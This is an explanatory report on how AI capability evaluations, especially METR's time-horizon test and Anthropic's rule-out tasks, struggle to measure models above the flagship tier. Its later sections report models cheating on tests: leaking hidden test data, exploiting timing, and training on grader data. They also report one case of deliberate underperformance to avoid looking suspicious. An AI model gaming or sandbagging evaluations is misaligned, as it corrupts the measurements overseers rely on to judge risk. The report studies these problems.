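# How capability evaluation keeps pace with AI models above the flagship tier

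## What capability tests are for, and what changed with models above the flagship

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Testers give the model a set of tasks, such as repairing faulty software or answering questions about viruses, and score its work against a rule set in advance. The company that builds a model usually runs most of the tests and reports them in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Government institutes and independent organisations run others, generally with access that the company grants them.

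The most common form of capability evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, measures how many real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub a model resolves. Testers use benchmarks and other capability evaluations mainly to compare models, track progress over time, and decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

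### Comparing models and tracking progress

Most people see capability tests used to compare models. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, lists its scores beside those of two other Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

Such gaps can be hard to interpret. On that test, Gemini ran at medium effort (the setting for how much work a model puts into a task), while Fable ran at very high effort. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, the companies' scores come from different tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the ranking of Anthropic's models depends on the scoring rule. Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a rubric, but trails it by 1785 to 1800 on an Elo rating, which ranks models by head-to-head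 comparison.

Saturation and contamination can each make a benchmark comparison worthless. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its practical maximum that it no longer separates them. Anthropic's April 2026 write-up of Claude Mythos Preview left out the chemical and biological tests that an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already saturated. Contamination means that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Coding benchmarks built from public repositories run this risk because the training data may include the published fix for each bug.

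Tracking progress means applying the same measure to successive models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Measuring such a trend requires tests on which the newest models still have room to improve.

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure with no questions to exhaust. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens (words or parts of words), the logarithm of perplexity is

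log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better prediction brings the number down. OpenAI published the figure for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed dataset from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

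However, perplexity misses much of a model's ability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ considerably in ability. Perplexity also does not show whether a model can break into a computer network, which is the kind of ability that safety decisions depend on.

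### Deciding whether a model is dangerous

Several developers have published policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

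The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, describes three ways for developers to find out which side of a threshold a model falls on. The one that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe, the developer can infer that it adds little risk. This works well for a middling model but is of little use for the most capable model a company has built, because no one has judged a stronger model safe.

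The next approach is to test for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think an attacker would need and struggle to get. If experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill, testers check whether the model can guide novices through laboratory protocols. The most direct approach simulates a large part of the threat. Novices attempt a harmless version of the core steps, some with the model and some without, and the difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. According to the Forum, these studies take so many people and so much money that developers may be unable to run one for every model.

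Whichever approach testers choose, the score depends on how they set up the test. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that, on one task, Claude Opus 4.6 sped up a program 190-fold in the standard set-up and 427-fold in an experimental one.

The difference was the harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step through a task. Harnesses matter less for some newer models. Earlier Claude models struggled to play Pokémon FireRed even with a harness that supplied extra tools, but Anthropic reported at Claude Fable 5's launch that it finished the game from screenshots alone.

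Testers also have to choose which version of the model to test. Slow tests often have to begin before the final model exists, so they may be run on a snapshot, a version saved at one point in training. Anthropic ran its biology trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, then used quick automated tests to check that the final model had comparable abilities. This is a reasonable shortcut, but applying the trial results to the final model then depends on the automated tests.

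### What a failure proves, and what a pass proves

Developers have relied heavily on rule-out evaluations, which are tests that a dangerous model would have to pass, so failing one shows that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic used its automated research tasks this way. A model that could not do them lacked skills it would probably need to greatly speed up AI research.

Let a be the model's ability, t the ability needed to pass the test, and D the ability at which the model becomes dangerous. Suppose that t is no higher than D. If the model fails, then a < t ≤ D, so it is below the danger level. If it passes, we know only that a ≥ t, and its ability may be just over t or far beyond D. Passing twenty tests only raises this lower bound to the level of the hardest one.

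A useful rule-out test must therefore be hard enough for the model to fail but no harder than the dangerous task it stands in for. As models improve, fewer tests meet both conditions. If a model passes every test, its developer cannot tell from the scores whether the tests were too easy or the model is close to the threshold. Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos Preview, which passed the research tasks and saturated many of the company's other objectively scored evaluations.

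One solution is a test set at or above the danger level, so that passing it would show the model is dangerous. For biological weapons, such a test would come close to carrying out the dangerous act. Legal and safety limits push testers back to harmless substitutes, and testers then have to argue about how well those substitutes represent the real task.

The upper bound from a failure also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the model failed for lack of ability. It may instead have refused to answer, had poor tools, or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The system card for Mythos Preview describes a case where this assumption was doubtful. Outside testers gave an early snapshot an unpublished machine learning problem with five key insights to find. The model did not complete the task, but it found four of the insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers saw real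 weaknesses, including poor judgement about the quality of its own ideas, but the model had also run under a severe time limit. Anthropic therefore treated the result as a lower bound on its ability.

The other assumption is that the dangerous act requires the tested skill, and experts may choose the wrong skill to test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that is bad at inventing new biological threats but might still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. A failing score is strong evidence only if testers have tried hard to elicit the skill and have good reason to think the dangerous act requires it.

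### The tier above the flagship

Anthropic sells its models in tiers that differ in ability, speed and price. From lowest to highest, these are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and the Mythos class. The flagship tier is the line a developer sold as its most capable before it introduced a higher tier, which for Anthropic was Opus. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) still called Opus the flagship in May, while noting that the new version lagged behind Mythos.

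Models in the Mythos class come in two packages. Mythos models have restricted access. Fable models are the same models with added safeguards for general use, among them the fallback, which automatically hands a flagged request to a less capable Claude model. The releases in 2026 ran as follows:

- 7 April: Claude Mythos Preview, for a limited set of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.
- 9 June: Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Anthropic later suspended access to both and then restored it; Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributed the withdrawal to government directives.
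- 1 September: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
- 9 November: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on the same division, as set out in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Every new model is expected to beat the last, but the tier above the flagship was hard to evaluate because the improvement was large and too few tests were difficult enough to measure it. *Claude models explained*, Anthropic's guide for customers, says that Opus and Fable can solve almost all the questions on some benchmarks. It adds that larger models such as Fable tend to show more wisdom, creativity and writing skill than their similar scores would suggest, and advises customers to try the models on their own work. Anthropic sells the more expensive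 model and so has an interest in giving this advice, but the advice is in effect an admission that standard benchmarks can miss the difference a customer is paying for.

OpenAI's strongest models raise the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% to Fable 5.2's 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, and 71.0% to 73.4% on a test of reading charts. When models score this close together, a test that is too easy for one will usually be too easy for the other. Outside evaluators also face this difficulty. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

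Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Published scores are therefore for models some way behind the best in existence.

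A test timed for the public release can come too late, because staff may already have been using the model for weeks. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. Before allowing internal use, it held a 24-hour alignment review to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

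### Three ways for a score to be missing

A missing or uninformative score usually has one of three causes.

The test may be too easy. Anthropic stopped reporting its research tasks that have a maximum score because they no longer distinguished recent generations of models. It kept the tasks with no upper limit, such as one that measures how many times faster a program runs. These tasks can still rank models that have all passed the score once considered alarming, but they cannot rule out the capability of concern in those models.

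The test may be defective because its questions are ambiguous or its scoring program rejects correct answers. A low score may then result from these defects, and a high score from luck or cheating. Anthropic dropped a set of short computational biology tasks from the Mythos Preview card after developing concerns about the task specifications and scorers. These faults do the most harm near the top of the scale, where a few broken questions can outweigh the real difference between two strong models.

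Testers may also be unable to run a test in time, or at all. A trial with human participants can take longer than the time between finishing a model and releasing it, and an outside group may have only days of access. Safeguards can also prevent testers from measuring the intended model. When Fable hands a cybersecurity question to an Opus model, the answer reflects Opus's ability, so for its cybersecurity and protein-design tests Anthropic lists the scores of Mythos 5.2 in Fable's column. Harder questions would not solve these problems, because the testers lack time, money or access to the model without its safeguards, and the developer controls most of that.

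## METR's time-horizon test reaches its upper limit

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against release dates became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the model's estimated time horizon was longer than almost every task in the test.

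A 16-hour time horizon describes how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work alone. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times also start with little background, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need less time.

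### How METR computes a time horizon

METR tested Mythos Preview on Time Horizon 1.1, a version of the test with 228 tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to 30 hours. For example, training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) takes around 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

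METR first times hired professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, on the tasks. METR gives them the same instructions as the models and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. For tasks without usable human times, METR relies mainly on expert estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, put the share of such tasks at 29%.

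Next METR tests the model. Staff choose a harness, adjust it on a small practice set, and then launch six independent runs of the model on each task. (Some earlier models had eight.)

The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

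Here t is the human time for the task and p(t) is the predicted chance that the model succeeds. Fitting the curve sets h and β to the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight hours to sixteen.

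METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate the result. It calculates a confidence interval by repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. These are roughly the figures for Mythos Preview, although they are not equally well sourced. METR published 16 hours as a minimum, while the 80% figure, 3 hours and 6 minutes, comes from a news item, Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon*. For p = 0.8 the term in brackets is 1/4, so:

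3.1 = 16 × (1/4)^(1/β)

β = ln 4 / ln(16/3.1) ≈ 1.386 / 1.641 ≈ 0.845

The predicted success rate on a 40-hour task is then:

p(40) = 1 / (1 + (40/16)^0.845) ≈ 1 / 3.17 ≈ 0.32

The model should therefore complete about a third of 40-hour tasks, but the suite contains none, so this prediction comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

### Mythos Preview and the shortage of long tasks

METR had access to an early version of Mythos Preview for a limited period in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. With the slope from the example and the two ends of that interval as h, the predicted success rate on a 40-hour task ranges from 21% to 57%.

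The interval is wide because only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If a model passes two of those five, one more pass would raise its observed success rate from 40% to 60%, moving it across the 50% line. The same change would raise its success rate on the whole suite by less than half a percentage point. Even if the five tasks were a random sample of all such tasks, three passes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

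In the real calculation, the shorter tasks also affect the curve, so one task does not move the horizon this abruptly. But a strong model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, so they provide little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to one half.

Running the model more times on the same five tasks would not help much either, because a model tends to always pass or always fail a given task. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs agreed for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Thirty runs on five tasks therefore provide much less information than one run on each of thirty tasks.

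METR responded on 8 May 2026 by adding a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, and it stopped giving precise estimates beyond that point. According to The Decoder, METR said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but that numbers in this range were not robust enough for precise comparisons or for extending the trend. The test could therefore show that Mythos Preview was very capable, but could not measure how far ahead it was.

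### A larger suite and a more fragile estimate

METR had anticipated the shortage and had already enlarged the test once. In January 2026 it released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added 73 tasks to the previous suite of 170, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, had scoring errors, or were easy to pass by exploiting a loophole. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

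The new suite narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the lengths of the other 26. The new suite also changed the results for models METR had already tested. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57%. Since 2023, the longest horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one.

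Then METR found a mistake in its curve fitting. The software applied regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values, to the slope β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. METR corrected the error on 3 March 2026, before it published the Mythos Preview result, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

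The error prompted METR's Alexander Barry to check how much other choices mattered. His note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours. In one check, he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This improved the model's results, yet its estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the logistic curve shallow. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

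Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When Barry removed the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to just over seven hours. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Contamination could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thought it more likely that Opus 4.6 was good at optimisation problems, and that a few tasks can have a large effect on the result.

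The task lengths are uncertain too. Barry found that 80% of METR's estimated lengths were within a factor of four of the true value, so a task estimated at 16 hours could plausibly take from 4 to 64. The longest estimates are also likely to be too high, since some tasks are at the top only because of an error. Barry's attempt to correct for this cut the best models' horizons by around 30%, although he could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

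Some corrections raise the estimated horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A small change is expected, because if every task took twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same.

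The growth rate would be wrong if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones, and METR has the fewest human completion times for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also showed that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models together. Tasks that take people two minutes were about as hard for models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They warned that difficulty could also level off, or rise unusually steeply, for tasks beyond the present range. Until METR has tasks of that length, no one can tell how much harder a 100-hour task is than a 20-hour one.

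### Would a stricter standard remove the limit?

One possible response is that METR's 50% success threshold is too low, since few employers would hand over work to a system that fails half the time. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's time horizon is about three hours, well within the range the suite can measure, and at 99% it would be shorter still. On this view, the test is far from its upper limit if it is used to measure the length of tasks a model can complete reliably.

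METR's Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original time-horizon paper, acknowledges in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. But the 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so whatever distorts one can distort the other. If a model improved only on very long tasks, its 80% horizon could even fall, because the new successes would make the curve shallower.

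The 99% horizon that the formula gives, about four minutes for the model in the worked example, means very little because it depends on the curve being accurate at its extreme end, and Barry's checks showed that the curve fits very easy tasks poorly. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon properly. Time Horizon 1.1 has fewer than 300 tasks in total. So many are needed because a model with a true success rate of 99% will usually complete thirty tasks without a failure, and so will a much better model. With about 300 tasks, a model at exactly 99% would get a perfect score only 5% of the time, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the true rate is above 99%.

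The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon is zero.

Even a perfect test of 99% reliability would not show when a model becomes dangerous, which is the most important question for safety. A company that wants to replace an employee needs reliability, but someone who wants to break into a network may need only one success. A model that completes a 16-hour task half the time could therefore be dangerous well before it is dependable.

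### How realistic the tasks are

Other critics object to the tasks themselves. In *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, January 2026), Nathan Witkin pointed to METR's own finding that models did worse on "messy" tasks, which more closely resemble ordinary software work. No model had succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks. Witkin argued that this should have been METR's main result, since METR accepted that those tasks were more realistic.

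METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR also found that models performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The 30% figure is dated because it comes from the original study, whose newest models predate Mythos Preview by about a year.

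The tasks require no knowledge of a particular company or codebase because the comparison between a person and a model would otherwise be unfair. Kwa adds that developers can, and extensively do, train models on any task that a program can grade. A test graded this way will therefore overstate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than those AI companies build for training, and such tasks are difficult to build.

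Kwa's main defence is that the time horizon was meant to estimate a rate of growth. If models are always ten times worse at messy work than at clean work, every horizon is ten times too long for ordinary jobs, but the doubling time is still right. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, with very different starting points, which gives this some support. Horizons for using a computer through its screen, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

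The defence works only if the gap between models' performance on clean and messy work stays about the same. Developers have a strong incentive to train on gradable tasks, so models could improve faster on METR's tests than on the work the tests are meant to represent, and the chart would then overstate progress. The shortage of long tasks does not cancel this out, because Mythos Preview's 16 hours may be too low for well-specified programming tasks and still much too high for the rest of a programmer's job.

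*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the blogger shash42, warned that a developer could improve its position on the chart by training on the topics of a few gradable tasks, perhaps without meaning to. In 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and the post counted only 14 tasks in that range, all on publicly known topics.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

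In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then an unreleased OpenAI model. This time the difficulty was deciding what counted as a success.

METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods, instead of solving the task as intended. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to one task that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it, and in another case it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. GPT-5.4 had shown a milder form of the problem. Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives that model's horizon as 5.7 hours under the usual rules and 13 hours with exploits allowed.

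For Sol, the gap was far larger. METR (2026) published three estimates in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

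Each method has a weakness. If METR counts cheating as failure, it assumes that Sol could not have solved the task honestly, when Sol may just have found a quicker way to pass. The resulting estimate of 11.3 hours is therefore probably too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview.

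Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it did not do. The resulting time horizon is also nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it is not a neutral compromise. The interval from this method extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

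METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. In assessing risk, it still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that Sol met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety policy.

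METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable in the circumstances, but it is weaker evidence than a direct test. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing. The trend shows what to expect from a typical new model, but evaluators most need to notice a model that departs from it.

OpenAI also had the right, under a non-disclosure agreement, to review and approve METR's post. METR said both sides understood the review to cover only confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

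METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and had shared incidents from internal use. Because these problems had been discovered, METR thought OpenAI would probably also detect more serious ones. R&D World reported that OpenAI's system card acknowledged cases of cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

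Cheating that METR misses distorts the measurement more than cheating it catches, because an undetected exploit is counted as an ordinary success and lengthens the measured time horizon. A later model that shows less cheating may be more honest or may be better at hiding it, and METR said it would be more worried about a model that had learned to evade detection. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats.

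### Models that METR has not measured

The test is slow partly because METR has to check for cheating. The roughly 1,000 runs take about a day in principle, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. The software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and METR has to restart runs. It then uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in the results, and several people review the suspicious-looking runs. For an unreleased model, METR also has to set up access controls and work out how an unfamiliar system behaves.

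METR does not have the staff to measure the time horizon of every model, and it publishes a figure only when it considers the result reliable. A model can be missing from its chart for either reason. On its results page, METR lists three recent models without a time horizon (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) and tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

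Longer tasks were the obvious way to raise the test's upper limit, and METR added some in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By then, about eight months after METR tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic had released three newer generations of Mythos-class models.

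## How Anthropic judged whether Mythos Preview could automate AI research

METR's test measures whether a model can finish a set task. Anthropic had to answer a broader question about whether Mythos Preview could do the work of the people who build AI models, or make that work go much faster. In the April 2026 system card, Anthropic concluded that it could not. The company had reached the same conclusion about earlier models using automated tests, but those tests were no longer useful, so it relied mainly on what its staff had seen of the model at work.

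### The threshold for automated research

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if automation by AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added that "competitive cost" means within a factor of five.

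The danger is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do more of the building. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's most acute scenario, in which one year brings progress equivalent to scaling up AI development by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. Anthropic treats a doubling, which is tiny by comparison, as a potential early warning.

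Only acceleration that AI causes counts towards the threshold. If Anthropic doubled its pace by hiring researchers and buying computing power, no model would have crossed the threshold. This restriction fits the concern about a feedback loop, but it makes the threshold hard to test, because someone has to decide how much of any speed-up came from AI.

### Results on the rule-out tasks

Anthropic used its automated research tasks as rule-out evaluations to judge whether earlier models could automate AI research. Most of the tasks have reference scores that correspond to an amount of human working time. In the kernel task, the model makes a small piece of code run faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work.

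| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human-equivalent mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel (times faster) | 190 | 399 | 200 = 8 hours; 300 = 40 hours |
| Language-model training (times faster) | 34 | 52 | 4 = 4 to 8 hours |
| Time-series forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 20.96 | 30.87 | 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

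Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on every task and passed all the marks for four and eight hours of work. It passed the 40-hour marks for the kernel and for forecasting but missed the one for the compiler. (The card also states that the model exceeded the top human marks on all the tasks, which its own table contradicts.)

Logically, one failure is enough to rule a model out if automated research requires the skill the model lacks. Anthropic did not make this argument about the compiler task, and it would have been weak because much AI research involves no compiler writing. A better harness might also have raised the score, just as one lifted Opus 4.6 past the 40-hour mark on the kernel task.

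The larger problem is that the marks stop at 40 hours of work. A 52-fold speed-up in language-model training is 13 times the mark for four to eight hours of work, but Anthropic had no mark for a month of work. Much research also has no agreed score. Anthropic therefore said that the suite no longer provided evidence that the model was below the threshold. It published the results only for comparison with earlier models and did not use them in its decision.

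Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before on these tasks. In the language-model training task, the score depends on how long one part of the program takes to run. The model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timed part only had to look up a stored answer. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic checks every transcript for cheating, refusals and broken tools. It excluded the flagged runs from the final scores, and a person reviewed every run that set a top score. The exclusions mattered less than in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, because Anthropic's decision did not depend on the scores.

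The scores would also mislead if Mythos Preview had held back. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and rate each for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. A researcher reviewed the twenty it flagged, all from AI research tasks, and classed one as possible sandbagging. In that run, Mythos Preview had used administrator access to find the correct answers and could have submitted predictions with almost no error. It chose less accurate predictions, though still unfair ones, because a perfect result would look suspicious. In four other runs, it found a way to cheat, declined to use it and submitted a lower-scoring answer. The check is somewhat reassuring, but it relied on a weaker model reading a stronger model's written reasoning, so it could miss underperformance that the stronger model never wrote about.

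### The evidence that replaced the tasks

Everyday use became the main evidence. Staff had worked with the model for about six weeks when Anthropic published the card. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination under the policy, drew on conversations with employees and observations of their research progress. The officer judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Such evidence covers work that no benchmark includes, such as long projects with unclear goals. But it is hard to repeat, and the people supplying it work for the company whose model they are judging.

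In a survey of 18 staff, one respondent thought the model could already replace a junior researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its harness. Respondents said its weaknesses included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, choosing promising ideas and checking its own work.

Most respondents thought the model could not yet replace even a junior researcher, which is meaningful because that is a much lower bar than replacing everyone. But the sample was small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 18 respondents at random, one in 18 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from under 1% to about 27% of staff. Anthropic also suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those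 discussions this time. If such discussions focus on the people who said yes, they can only lower the count.

The card also describes three failures that Anthropic considered representative:

- A user asked for a tutorial on adapting optimisations for graphics processors to a different chip. The user caught four separate factual errors, and kept finding errors after asking the model to check its facts.
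- The model gave two confident and contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own programming interface handles consecutive messages. A single test request would have settled the matter, but the model sent one only when the user told it to.
- After optimising a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as its new best result.

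Several people at Anthropic had been working full time on problems like these for months, and the company did not expect better prompting or more feedback to fix them. The third failure is especially relevant because a researcher who treats noise as progress will lead colleagues to pursue improvements that do not exist. But the examples show what kinds of mistakes the model makes, not how often it makes them, so a reader cannot tell from them whether it is less reliable than a new graduate.

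The outside test, in which Mythos Preview found four of five research insights and Opus 4.6 found two, is harder to interpret. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, try out and implement those four insights, which is a substantial amount of research work. But the problem was well defined, gave fairly fast feedback and depended little on other people's code, so it was probably easier to automate than most AI research. The testers also saw the model test its hypotheses too little and draw overconfident conclusions. Anthropic's staff had independently complained of much the same faults, and this agreement is some of the better support for the company's judgement.

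### Why a fourfold productivity gain might not double progress

A model could speed up research dramatically without replacing anyone if it were extremely good at a few important parts of the job. Anthropic thought this unlikely by default and expected staff to notice such an ability. It also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be without any AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times.

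Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain in researchers' productivity raised the pace of progress by less than a factor of two, and that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. The company argued that progress also depends on computing power, which researchers need to test promising ideas at scale. If they produce four times as many ideas with the same number of chips, many of the ideas have to wait.

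A simple formula shows what this implies. Let u be the gain in researchers' output and m the resulting gain in the pace of progress:

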